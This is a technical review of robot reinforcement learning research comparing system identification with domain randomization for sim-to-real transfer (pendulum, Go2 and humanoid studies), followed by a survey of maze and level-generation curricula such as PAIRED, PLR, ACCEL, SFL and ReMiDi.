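The task is to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there with a weak motor. One simulator stands in for reality, with a pendulum of mass 2.0 and length 1.5, values the learner never sees. The training simulator starts from an engineer's guess of 1.0 for both and is otherwise identical. The torque from gravity is proportional to mass times length, so the first pendulum is three times as hard to hold up as the one the engineer assumed.

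Each run has two settings, the number of measurement rollouts n and the randomization width w.

1. The program applies random motor torques to the hidden pendulum for n rollouts and records its motion with a noisy sensor.
2. It tries 61 masses and 61 lengths, all between 0.3 and 3.0, and keeps the pair that best predicts the pendulum's speed one step ahead. If n is zero, it keeps the engineer's guess.
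3. It trains a policy for 75,000 steps. Every episode draws a new mass and length from a range around the estimate, so a w of 0.2 means up to 20 per cent either way.
4. It tests the policy on the hidden pendulum for 20 episodes without further training.

Rizvi and Tomar tried five values of n, from 0 to 50, and five of w, from 0 to 0.5. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 250 runs. The return is a sum of penalties, so a score closer to zero is better.

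| Training | Mean return on the hidden pendulum |
|---|---|
| No data, guessed values only | −771 |
| No data, 50% either side of the guess | −764 |
| No data, full range from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 rollouts, no randomization | about −420 |
| 10 rollouts, no randomization | −344 |
| 50 rollouts, no randomization | −337 |

The first ten rollouts raised the return by 427 points, and the next forty added almost nothing. Randomizing around a measured estimate made the policy worse. The widest setting lowered the return by 165 to 198 points, however many rollouts were used for the estimate, and even a width of 0.2 lowered it by 18 to 35.

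Without data, a range centred on the guess cannot include the hidden pendulum, because a width of 0.5 only reaches a mass of 1.5. Rizvi and Tomar therefore trained on the full range as well, which does include it. The score, −749, was statistically indistinguishable from the score without randomization. They explain that a single policy for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum, much like the single speed in the friction example. Gravity's pull varies a hundredfold across that range, and the standard form of their training algorithm, soft actor-critic, gives the policy no memory for telling the pendulums apart.

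The main pattern held in smaller sweeps with other hidden pendulums and noise levels, though the amounts changed. When the hidden pendulum was close to the guess, with a mass of 1.5 and a length of 1.2, measuring added only 29 points. When it was further away, with a mass of 2.5 and a length of 2.0, randomization helped a policy trained without data, since only a wide range came near the true values. With twice the sensor noise, the estimate kept improving for nearly fifty rollouts.

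### A favourable case for measurement

Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that this setting is favourable. The training simulator can reproduce the hidden pendulum exactly, only two parameters are unknown, and there is only one task. They expect breadth to be more useful when the simulator lacks some of the real physics.

They also suspect that 75,000 steps may be too few for the wide ranges, and a rough count supports this. At 200 steps an episode, the policy trains for 375 episodes. If an episode is useful only when the mass and the length are both in the tenth of their full range around the hidden pendulum's values, the chance is one in a hundred, so about four episodes are useful. The widest ranges also include pendulums that the motor can barely control.

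Randomization takes no time on the hidden pendulum, so every rollout goes into measurement, whatever the randomization width. The experiment therefore doesn't divide a budget between measurement and randomization, although the title refers to one. It tests whether extra width helps after the measurements have been made, which is still a useful question.

The estimates were poor. On a plot of mass against length, the guess lies 1.12 from the true values, and after fifty rollouts the estimates were still 0.64 away on average. Rizvi and Tomar blame the finite grid and the sensor noise, which also biases the fit. The policies that did best had therefore also trained on a pendulum with the wrong mass and length, though one that was more useful for training. The paper reports no policy trained at the true values, so its claim that a few rollouts closed most of the gap is relative to the best score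 in the experiment, which falls short of what an optimal controller would achieve.

### Measured models on real robots

Real robots have more unknowns, and standing still or walking steadily may reveal little about some of them. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SPI-Active to deal with this.

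1. The robot runs existing controllers while the engineers record its motion.
2. A program cuts the recording into clips, starts the simulator from the first moment of each clip and replays the same commands. It searches for the masses, inertias and motor parameters that keep the simulated motion closest to the recording.
3. Using these first estimates, the program looks for walking commands that would make the motion depend strongly on the unknown parameters. The measure of this dependence is called Fisher information, and the more of it a recording contains, the more precise an estimate can be.
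4. The robot carries out those commands, and the program fits the parameters again.

The researchers tested the method on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, carrying a 4.7-kilogram payload, about a third of the robot's weight. They also tried the method's first two steps on the humanoid G1. The table gives errors on the real robots relative to those of a policy trained with the standard model and moderate randomization, so 1.00 means no change and lower is better.

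| Task | Standard model, wider randomization | Fitted model | Fitted again after informative motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Following velocity commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Following tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Humanoid, velocity commands | 1.10 | 0.87 | not tested |

Wider randomization clearly hurt performance on the jumps but helped with tilt commands. On tilt commands it also beat the first fitted model, probably because the robot had not tilted enough in the first recordings to reveal the relevant parameters. The paper's headline improvement of 42 to 63 per cent excludes this task, on which the full method improved by 27 per cent.

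Sobanbabu and colleagues still randomized the fitted models, varying the body's mass by 20 per cent either way, moving its centre of mass by up to 10 centimetres and adding random torques. So their experiment compares moderate randomization around a fitted model with wider randomization around an unfitted one.

They also gave the fitted models a better description of the motors:

torque delivered = κ × tanh(torque requested / κ)

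With a κ of 25, a request for 5 newton-metres yields 4.9, but a request for 20 yields only 16.6. The policies with wider randomization trained without this formula, and varying the robot's mass cannot reproduce a motor that weakens under load. In a separate test, using the formula with a different κ for each type of joint cut the forward-jump error to 0.55 times its value with ideal motors. Multiplying every torque by one constant instead raised the error to 1.30 times that value. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from adding physics that the simulation lacked.

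As with the pendulum, the estimates were useful but inaccurate. The fitted body mass rose by 2.4 kilograms, about half the payload, while one of the inertias rose from 0.025 to 0.391, more than the payload's shape can explain. If the standard figure for the unloaded body is right, the loaded body weighed 11.6 kilograms, above the 11.2-kilogram upper end of the randomized range around the fitted mass. The policies trained on that range still did best. Sobanbabu and colleagues suspect that errors in several parameters partly compensated for one another. Such a fit may predict the kind of motion that was recorded well but fail on other kinds.

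Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification*, measured much less. They took one motor out of a small two-legged robot, clamped it to a table and recorded it swinging a rod. Their simulator is differentiable, meaning it can calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the predicted motion. The program used these calculations to adjust the motor's friction, damping and rotor inertia until the simulated swings matched the recorded ones.

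In seven-second runs on the real robot, a policy trained with the fitted motors walked 1.64 metres in the commanded direction and turned 27 degrees off course. A policy trained with the original simulator walked 1.12 metres and turned 109 degrees. Neither policy was trained with randomization, and the original simulator had no joint friction or damping. The result shows how much a simple measurement can improve a crude model, but Kovalev and colleagues did not test whether varying friction and damping would have worked just as well.

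### Learned motors and missing linkages

Engineers can also model a motor without choosing a formula, by training a small neural network, called an actuator network, to predict a joint's torque from its recent positions and speeds. The simulator uses this prediction in place of an ideal motor. Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues used this approach for legged robots in 2019. Sobanbabu and colleagues point out that it requires recordings of the true torque.

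*Isaac Sim-to-Real* applied the same idea to the Unitree Go1 in 2026. Its engineers recorded joint data while a policy ran on the robot, then used the data to train a network with three layers of 64 units. They still randomized other quantities, including foot friction from 0.4 to 1.1 and the masses of the robot's parts from 0.8 to 1.3 times their standard values. The robot reached 2 metres per second without further training. The engineers give no figures separating the network's contribution from that of the randomization.

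A network can also be wrong about motions missing from its data. Kovalev and colleagues tried one and found its predictions erratic where they had few recordings. Collecting more would have meant driving the motor into states that might damage it, so they fitted the simulator's built-in parameters instead.

ASAP, a humanoid robotics project from 2025, trained a network to adjust each of the policy's actions in the simulator to make up for physics that the simulator lacks. Sobanbabu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ASAP, warn that corrections of this kind can fit the recorded motions too closely and fail on other tasks.

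Sometimes engineers know exactly what a simulator leaves out. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, worked with a four-legged robot whose knee motors sit near the hips and move the lower legs through linkages. Simulators often treat such a leg as a simple chain, with one motor at each joint. For the real leg, the motors' contribution to the torque needed at the hip is

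(J₁ + J₂) × hip acceleration + J₂ × knee acceleration

where J₁ and J₂ are the inertias of the two motors. The simple chain includes only J₁ × hip acceleration. Randomizing J₁ changes the size of that term but never makes the hip respond to the knee, just as no randomized parameter produced a spring in the swivel joint.

Hong and colleagues measured the motors and legs and added the missing terms to the simulator. When the real robot walked in a circle, the average difference between its motion and the simulated motion fell from 17.3 to 9.9 per cent of the commanded speed. They did not compare this method with randomization.

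### When more accuracy may not pay

Truong, Chernova and Batra found that a less detailed simulator led to better transfer in robot navigation, which partly motivated the pendulum study. A plausible reason is that a navigation policy decides where the robot should go, so simulating its movement in detail may add computation and opportunities for error without improving those decisions. This is a good argument against adding simulator accuracy that the task doesn't need, but it doesn't support using wide parameter ranges, since a simple simulator can have fixed parameters.

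Rizvi and Tomar discuss two other studies that appear to oppose their own. One, AdaptSim, chooses simulator parameters according to how well the resulting policy performs the task. By their account, it argues that this can work better than matching the real dynamics when no setting makes the simulator fully match the real system. For example, if a simulator has no joint springs, a slightly wrong leg mass may give a better policy than the true mass because it partly reproduces the effect of the springs. The fitted values for the Go2 may have helped in a similar way. But AdaptSim still depends on data from the target system, so the disagreement is more about what engineers should fit than about whether they should measure.

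The other study, by Valassakis and colleagues, supports randomization more directly. They found that adding random forces during training was competitive with methods that adapt to the real system during use, again where the simulator could not represent that system. TOCABI's results with random networks are consistent with this. Rizvi and Tomar reply that the pendulum has no such mismatch, so the findings do not contradict each other. That seems right, but it means the pendulum experiment is of little help for the many robots whose simulators lack important physics.

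A wide training range also has an advantage when a system changes after engineers have measured it. The fitted Go2 model describes a robot with its payload attached. Once the robot puts the payload down, its body weighs 6.9 kilograms, below the 7.5 at which the randomized range began. The policy might cope, but its training did not cover this case. The engineers could also measure the unloaded robot and train for both cases, or use a wider range and a policy with memory. Sobanbabu and colleagues list as a limitation that their method does not identify the system during use.

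### The odds of sampling the real system

With two unknown parameters, a training episode falls in the right tenth of both ranges once in a hundred draws. If d parameters vary independently and uniformly, the probability is 0.1 to the power d, or one in 100,000 for five parameters. For ten parameters, about as many as SPI-Active fitted on the Go2, it is one in ten billion, so a million training episodes would have a one in ten thousand chance of including a close match.

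The calculation overstates the problem for most robots, because a policy rarely needs every parameter to be close. The puck experiment varied 95 parameters and its policy still transferred, probably because only a few of them mattered much. If a task is sensitive to only three parameters, one episode in a thousand is a close match, however many others vary. But engineers seldom know in advance how many parameters matter. Even with only three, measuring one would make close matches ten times as common.

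The same probability appears in a proof in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021). The proof assumes a set of simulators, one of which behaves exactly like the real system. The policy has memory and maximizes average return when all the simulators are equally likely. The proof concerns how much less return this policy earns on the real system than the best policy for that system.

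To answer it, they construct a reference policy that uses its early experience to learn which simulator it is in, or at least to rule out poor guesses, and then acts accordingly. Suppose this policy loses at most C on every simulator. The randomized policy has at least as high an average return, so its average loss is also at most C. If there are M simulators, its losses add up to no more than M × C. No loss can be negative, so the loss on any one simulator, including the real one, is at most

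M × C

For a continuous range of parameters, the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality takes the place of 1/M. The bound becomes

C / ν + L × ε

where ν is the probability of drawing a simulator within a distance ε of the real system, and L limits how quickly the policy's return changes with that distance.

Suppose an episode lasts 10,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, and C is 50. If two parameters must each fall in the right tenth of their range, ν is 0.01 and the first term is 5,000, half of the largest possible return. With three parameters, the first term is 50,000, but no policy can lose more than 10,000, so the theorem no longer gives a useful bound. The policy may still transfer well, as it did in the puck experiment, but this proof would not explain why.

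The result is more encouraging for long tasks, because the policy has more time to benefit from what it learned at the start. In the general case with finitely many simulators, C grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. An episode a hundred times as long therefore allows only about ten times the total loss, so the loss allowed per step falls to about a tenth.

The proof holds only under several conditions that robots often violate. The real system must be in the set, so the simulator can't leave out any of its physics. Training must find the best policy with memory, although it failed to find even a good memoryless one for the HalfCheetah. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. A robot that falls and can't get up violates this condition, since one careless experiment may end the episode. Chen and colleagues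 show that without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task.

Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, object to the role of ν. They note that uniform sampling in a continuous space with many dimensions has an exponentially small chance of landing near the real system. For linear systems with noisy sensors, they study the policy with the smallest worst-case regret instead of the one with the highest average return. Their bound does not depend on how often training draws a simulator like the real system. It still requires the real system to be in the set of simulators, and it assumes that a program can find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which may be very hard in practice.

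Both proofs rely on memory. In the first, the reference policy succeeds by measuring the system during use rather than beforehand. A policy trained on a wide range can do the same if its memory and sensors are good enough. The pendulum policies could not do this, so their poor scores on the full range are evidence against training on a wide range without memory.

### Choosing the width from the data

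Engineers who have some measurements can use them to set the randomized range. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that chooses the distribution p that maximizes

Σ log E[P(next state | state, action, ξ)]

The sum runs over the recorded transitions, and the expectation E is over parameters ξ drawn from p. The method therefore favors a distribution whose simulators, taken together, make the recorded motion likely.

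They prove that as the amount of data grows, the fitted distribution narrows to a single point at the true parameters. The proof assumes that the simulator can represent the real system and that no other distribution would produce the same transitions. With unlimited data, the right width is therefore zero, which agrees with the pendulum result. But the Go2's misplaced mass and inertia suggest that the second assumption often fails, at least approximately, on legged robots, because quite different parameters can explain the same recording.

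How wide the range should be with limited data is a separate question. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study it for linear systems. They bound the extra cost of using a controller designed from N experiments, compared with the best controller for the real system. Apart from smaller terms, the bound has the form

a / N + 2 × tr(V × H)

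where a depends on the system and the measurements, V is the variance of the randomized parameters, and H describes how sensitive the controller's cost is to errors in them. The second term is the price of randomization. It is high for parameters that affect the task strongly and close to zero for those that hardly matter.

Setting V to zero gives the lowest bound, but the bound applies only once there are enough experiments. With fewer, a controller designed from the estimate alone may fail to stabilize the real system. Fujinami and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing over the region that, given the data, very probably contains the true parameters. The region's width is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so a hundred times as many experiments make it ten times narrower. They prove that with this choice the extra cost falls at the best possible rate, as it does for a controller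 designed from the estimate alone.

The advantage of randomization with little data is less certain. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that it needs fewer experiments than relying on the estimate, and their numerical experiments support this, but the theorem does not show that it does. Guarding against the worst case in the region may need even fewer experiments, though the resulting controller stays too cautious as more data arrive.

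The pendulum experiment did not test this recommendation, because it used the same widths after 5 rollouts as after 50. Rizvi and Tomar mention adapting the range to the data as future work. But such a range shrinks around the estimate, and the pendulum estimates were biased, so more data could have produced a narrow range around the wrong values.

### Where the disagreement remains

In practice, many engineers measure the system first and then randomize what remains uncertain. Tan and colleagues did this with the Minitaur, Aljalbout and colleagues recommend it, and it produced the best policies for the Go2. Rizvi and Tomar also recommend it in their conclusion, even though randomization never helped in their experiment once the pendulum had been measured.

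Strong evidence supports measuring a quantity first if engineers can easily weigh or fit it and it stays fixed in use. When the simulator cannot represent some of the physics, neither fitting its existing parameters nor widening their ranges adds what is missing, so engineers need a new term, a learned correction or disturbances from outside the parameter family.

The evidence still conflicts on how much randomization to keep once the model is good. Randomization worsened results on the measured pendulum but further narrowed the gap on the Minitaur. Bjelonic and colleagues transferred policies to three quadrupeds without randomizing the fitted dynamics, whereas Bellegarda and Nguyen's fast runner fell when its training did not vary the mass, even though the simulated mass was correct. Speed, contact and the quality of the fit may explain these differences, but each study changed several of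 them at once. Training with SPI-Active's fitted models, once without randomization and once with the wider range, could have helped settle this, but its experiments used only the moderate range.

Greater accuracy also does not always improve transfer. In the arm experiments by Bronars and colleagues, the joint settings that allowed the closest fit gave the worst transfer. Engineers should therefore judge a measurement both by how well the simulator predicts recorded motion and by how well the resulting policy performs on the machine.

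When a simulator omits a physical effect, it is still unclear whether to use real data to model the effect or to train against many random disturbances without real data. Hong and colleagues modelled the effect and the TOCABI researchers used disturbances, but they worked on different robots and neither group tried the other's approach. A direct comparison would use one robot, a simulator that lacks a known effect such as joint springs, and the same few minutes of recordings. It would test a fitted model, a learned correction and random disturbances, separately and together, first on the kind of motion recorded and then on a new kind.

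## Maze generators that produce impossible or useless levels

Even when a simulator is accurate, an agent may learn very little from most of its training levels. Researchers often study this problem with mazes, where the simulator doesn't have to match a real machine and the main decision is which mazes to train on.

Much of the work uses Minigrid, a family of small grid worlds. The agent sees a patch of five by five squares in front of it and can turn or step forward. If it reaches the goal, it earns

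1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

and otherwise it earns nothing. Dennis and colleagues used a 13-by-13 grid with a start, a goal and up to 50 wall squares. When a program places these at random, the walls sometimes seal off the goal. In many other mazes they hardly get in the way.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) recorded how often an agent solved randomly generated levels over the course of its training. Its mean solve rate was 69 per cent and its median was 99 per cent. The average learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate on a level, was only 0.01 out of a maximum of 0.25, which means the agent solved most levels almost every time or almost never.

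If the agent has probability p of solving a level and tries it twice, the chance of one success and one failure is 2p(1 − p). Here that averages about 2 per cent, so in a batch of 256 random levels the agent would get mixed results on about five. The agent can still learn from the other levels to reach the goal faster, but they do little to help it solve mazes it currently fails.

The problem is worse in some puzzles, such as Sokoban, where the agent has to push every box onto a storage square, so one unreachable box makes the whole level impossible. If each box and each storage square had an independent 90 per cent chance of being usable, only 12 per cent of levels with ten boxes would be solvable. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues trained agents on random Sokoban levels with one to ten boxes. In all eight training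 runs, the agents solved none of the 20 hand-designed test puzzles.

### Why minimizing the return produces impossible mazes

An automatic teacher meant to improve on random mazes could be rewarded for building mazes where the agent does worst. This would reward it for walling off the goal, because an impossible maze guarantees the lowest return.

Dennis and colleagues give an example with two levels, where the best achievable return is 100 on the first and 0 on the second. Policy A earns 0 on both levels. Policy B earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximizing the worst-case return selects A, because its lowest return is 0 and B's is −1. Minimizing the largest regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, selects B, because its regret is at most 1 while A's reaches 100 on the first level.

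The researchers also tested this on a simulated one-legged hopper, with a teacher that applied extra torques to its joints. Over 300 rounds of training, they raised the teacher's strength from a tenth of the hopper's strength to its full strength. A teacher that minimized the hopper's return eventually drove it to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. A teacher that maximized an estimate of regret kept the task feasible.

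Minimizing worst-case regret also guarantees a policy that solves every solvable level, provided that some policy can do so and that successes are rewarded enough more than failures. Suppose every success earns a reward between 75 and 100, and every failure earns between −1 and 0. A policy that solves every solvable level has a regret of at most 25 on those levels and at most 1 on impossible ones. Failing a solvable level gives a regret of at least 75, so a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret never fails one.

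The usual maze reward doesn't meet this condition, because solving a maze can earn anything from 0.1 to 1. If the best possible return on a long maze is 0.3, failing it loses 0.3, which is less than the 0.45 lost by solving a short maze for 0.5 when 0.95 was possible. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a policy that fails on long mazes.

### PAIRED and its second agent

The regret-based method that Dennis and colleagues tested is PAIRED, short for protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design. It trains the agent the engineers want, called the protagonist, alongside an antagonist agent and a neural network that generates mazes.

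1. The generator places the start, then the goal, then the walls, one square at a time.
2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training adjusts the generator and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

If a maze is impossible, both agents and the generator earn zero. The generator earns most from mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails. Because agents earn more for solving a maze quickly, the generator favours the easier of these mazes. For example, if the antagonist needs a tenth of the time limit for one maze and six tenths for another, its returns are 0.91 and 0.46. If the protagonist fails both, its estimated regret is higher on the easier one. As the protagonist learns the easy mazes, the generator has to produce harder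 ones.

Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on hand-designed mazes without further training, with ten trials for each of five training runs. PAIRED's agents solved a labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and a more irregular maze in 18 per cent. Agents whose teacher minimized the return solved the labyrinth in 10 per cent of trials and never solved the irregular maze. Agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

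Training on random mazes worked much better in later experiments. With Mead and colleagues' training settings, agents trained on random mazes solved a similar labyrinth 51 per cent of the time and a standard test maze 99 per cent of the time. PAIRED did about as well as random mazes overall. Random mazes probably failed in 2020 partly because the agents were trained too little or with different settings.

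PAIRED's success also depends on how the generator builds a maze. Dennis and colleagues tried a version in which the generator went through all 169 squares in order, choosing a start, a goal, a wall or nothing for each. The longest routes its agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual version. They suspect that the untrained generator mostly built impossible mazes, which would have made every regret estimate zero and left the generator with nothing to learn from.

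There is another explanation here, although this may happen with some generators. If the generator chose a start or goal a second time, the program moved it to the current square. Random choices would usually leave both near the last square, so the first routes would be very short. The expected number of walls is also about the same in both versions, roughly 42.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) tried to make PAIRED's training more reliable. It mainly added a bonus for varied choices by the generator and both agents, and a term that trains one agent to imitate the other. With these changes, PAIRED performed about as well as methods that choose among randomly generated mazes. According to Mead and colleagues, however, learned generators still tend to do worse than those methods.

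### Replaying useful mazes and editing them

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), by Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel, introduced a method (PLR) that uses a random level generator instead of training one, and stores the levels that seem most useful.

1. At the start of an episode, the program decides at random whether to create a new level or replay a stored one.
2. The agent attempts the level, and the program gives the level a score for how much the agent could still learn from it.
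3. If a new level scores higher than the lowest-scoring stored level, it takes that level's place.
4. When replaying, the program favours levels with high scores and levels that it has not used for a long time.

The probability of replaying a particular stored level is

(1 − ρ) × (its share of the scores) + ρ × (its share of the waiting time)

Suppose three levels have scores of 6, 3 and 1, the program last used them 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago, and ρ is 0.3. The replay probabilities are then 45, 30 and 25 per cent. Without the waiting time they would be 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The adjustment matters because a score reflects what the agent could do when it last played the level, and the agent may have improved or forgotten something since. (The method can also rank or otherwise transform the scores first, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* sets out in its version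 of the formula.)

PLR can respond quickly when the agent changes because it only has to choose different stored levels, whereas PAIRED has to retrain its generator. But *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that the original PLR lacks PAIRED's theoretical guarantee. The paper's modified version, robust PLR, uses new random levels only to calculate scores and trains the agent only on replayed levels. This guarantees the smallest worst-case regret if the scores equal the true regret and the agent and the level selection reach an equilibrium. Robust PLR is slower because it discards the experience from new levels, and in one of Rutherford and colleagues' environments it took about twice as long as the original.

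ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds editing to PLR. After the agent replays a high-scoring level, the program makes a few random changes, such as adding or removing a wall, and stores the edited level if it also scores high enough. A small change to a solvable maze often leaves it solvable, so ACCEL can reach difficult mazes through a series of easier ones. In Sokoban, Mead and colleagues allowed ACCEL to add or remove one box and its storage square at a time. Its agents solved 51 per cent of the test puzzles, compared with 36 per cent for PLR with the same scoring rule. Agents trained on random levels solved none.

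Replay methods are also used outside hand-written mazes. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), because many uniformly sampled levels contribute little to learning. It chooses which levels to replay based on the errors in the agent's predictions of its return.

### Estimating regret from the agent's own predictions

PLR has no antagonist, so it needs another way to estimate regret. The two most common estimates use the critic, a network trained alongside the policy to predict its future return. Let V_t be the critic's prediction at step t of an episode with T steps. The estimates, positive value loss (PVL) and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), are

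PVL = (1/T) Σ max(A_t, 0)

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ (R_max − V_t)

Here A_t measures how much better the rest of the episode went than the critic predicted at step t. It is the sum of the prediction errors from step t onwards, with less weight on later errors. R_max is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level.

Both estimates depend heavily on the critic's accuracy. Suppose solving a maze earns 1 and failing earns 0, without discounting, and the critic predicts the same value throughout an episode. If the critic correctly predicts the agent's success rate p on each maze, PVL averages p(1 − p), the same as learnability. Once the agent has solved the maze, MaxMC equals the true regret, 1 − p.

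But the agent sees only a few squares at a time, so its critic may not be able to tell an easy maze from an impossible one. The next table shows the average scores if the critic predicts 0.7, roughly the average success rate on Rutherford and colleagues' random levels, for every maze.

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | True regret | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 if impossible, 1 if solvable | 0 | −0.7 |
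| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

PVL now gives its highest score to mazes the agent has already mastered, and MaxMC cannot distinguish those from mazes the agent solves one time in ten. Neither gives a high score to a solvable maze the agent always fails, even though such a maze has the highest possible regret.

Rutherford and colleagues found a similar pattern in JaxNav, where a simulated robot must navigate around obstacles using laser range readings. They took 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1, and compared each level's MaxMC and PVL scores with its learnability. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many mastered levels still scored highly. They also suspect that the critic's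 poor predictions are the root cause.

The levels that PLR and ACCEL stored had an average learnability of only 0.01 to 0.02. The agent solved the median stored level between 95 and 100 per cent of the time. High success rates are partly expected, because the agent had trained on these levels. But even among the stored levels, the scores had no statistically significant correlation with learnability, so they did not show which levels were still useful.

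### Training on levels the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues therefore measured learnability directly. Their method, sampling for learnability (SFL), periodically generates thousands of random levels, runs the current policy on them and records its success rate p on each. It stores the levels with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), and trains on a random selection of them, sometimes mixed with new random levels. The levels it selected had an average learnability of 0.22, and the agent solved the median one 61 per cent of the time.

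On a level with success rate p, the agent has probability p of finding a solution it can learn from, and its success rate can rise by at most 1 − p. The product, p(1 − p), is a rough measure of expected improvement. PAIRED can produce the same quantity. If its two agents both have success rate p and the antagonist gets two attempts, the better of the antagonist's two returns averages 1 − (1 − p)². Subtracting the protagonist's average return, p, leaves p(1 − p).

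To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels for each environment and ran each trained agent ten times on every level. They selected the levels where that agent did worst, then ran it again on those levels so that bad luck in the first runs would not lower its score. Agents trained with SFL did better on their worst levels than agents trained with PLR, ACCEL or random levels. The methods' average results over all levels were much closer, since all of them solved the great majority.

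Two further tests suggest that the scoring rule was responsible. PLR and ACCEL both improved when the researchers replaced MaxMC with learnability. The researchers also tried exact regret, which is 1 − p if every level is solvable. It matched SFL in single-robot JaxNav, but only after they removed the impossible levels. When they left those levels in, 1 − p ranked them highest and the agent performed poorly.

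SFL's extra attempts added little training time in these experiments because the simulator could run thousands of levels at once on a graphics card. Training in single-robot JaxNav took about 46 minutes with SFL and 42 with PLR. The extra attempts could take much longer in a slow simulator. Rutherford and colleagues limit their claims to deterministic tasks with a clear success or failure, and suggest using the variance of the return for other tasks.

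### When the largest regret cannot be reduced

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a teacher with a perfect measure of regret can choose useless levels when the agent lacks information it needs to do well.

Suppose some levels are T-shaped corridors with the goal at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the agent can't see which. It earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for choosing the wrong one. A policy that always turns left has a regret of 2 when the goal is on the right. A policy that chooses at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in both corridors. Training can't reduce the larger of the two regrets below 1.

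The other levels are ordinary mazes with a reward of at most 0.9, so their regret is at most 0.9. A teacher that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing the corridors, even though the agent can learn nothing more from them and may still be unable to solve a maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The agent's worst-case regret is already as low as possible, so learning to solve the mazes would not reduce it.

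SFL would also have trouble with these corridors. An agent that chooses at random succeeds half the time, which gives the corridor the highest possible learnability score. The score measures how much the results vary, so it can't distinguish a skill the agent is still learning from random guessing.

Beukman and colleagues' solution is called ReMiDi, short for refining minimax regret distributions.

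1. The program first trains the agent on the levels with the highest regret, as usual, until learning has more or less stopped.
2. It then keeps the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that could arise on those levels.
3. Next, it looks for high-regret levels among those that the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones. It trains the agent only from the point where the difference becomes visible.
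4. It repeats the process with the remaining levels.

In the example, the agent learns to solve the mazes while still choosing at random in the corridors. If each round of training reaches an equilibrium, the agent keeps its original worst-case guarantee, and its largest regret on the remaining levels cannot rise.

One experiment compared Robust PLR with ReMiDi in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On some levels the agent can see which one, and it earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. On the rest the answer is hidden and the rewards are ten times as large. Guessing on a hidden level earns −9.7 on average, for a regret of 19.7, while the regret on a visible level is never more than 2. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the hidden levels, even when it scored levels by their exact regret, and its agent failed on the visible ones. ReMiDi's agent did equally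 well on the hidden levels and solved all the visible ones.

The pattern was similar with four simulated walking robots. On some levels the robot had to walk forward, and on others it had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. The four-legged "ant" earned an average walking return of 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with robust PLR. However, in a maze experiment where the teacher could blindfold the agent, robust PLR trained its agent almost exclusively on blindfolded levels, and the agent still solved many normal mazes.

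Beukman and colleagues designed these levels to have regret that the agent could not reduce, and they acknowledge that such regret has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to inaccurate estimates of regret, so more accurate estimates could make stagnation more common. Using ReMiDi also requires knowing which observations each set of levels can produce, which is easy to work out for a lever game but much harder for a realistic simulator.

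### Separating impossible levels from hard ones

Another approach is to keep the teacher that minimizes the agent's return but forbid it from choosing impossible levels. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues proposed this method, called FARR, in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022). The engineer sets a benchmark return, and a level counts as feasible if some agent could reach that return with enough training. The teacher then looks for the worst case among the feasible levels.

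In Dennis and colleagues' two-level example, a benchmark of 50 excludes the level where no policy can earn more than 0. On the remaining level, policy B earns 100 and policy A earns nothing, so the worst-case objective picks B. But the program still has to determine what a well-trained agent could achieve on each level, which is the same information that regret requires. If the benchmark is too high, the teacher will also exclude difficult levels that the agent should learn to handle.

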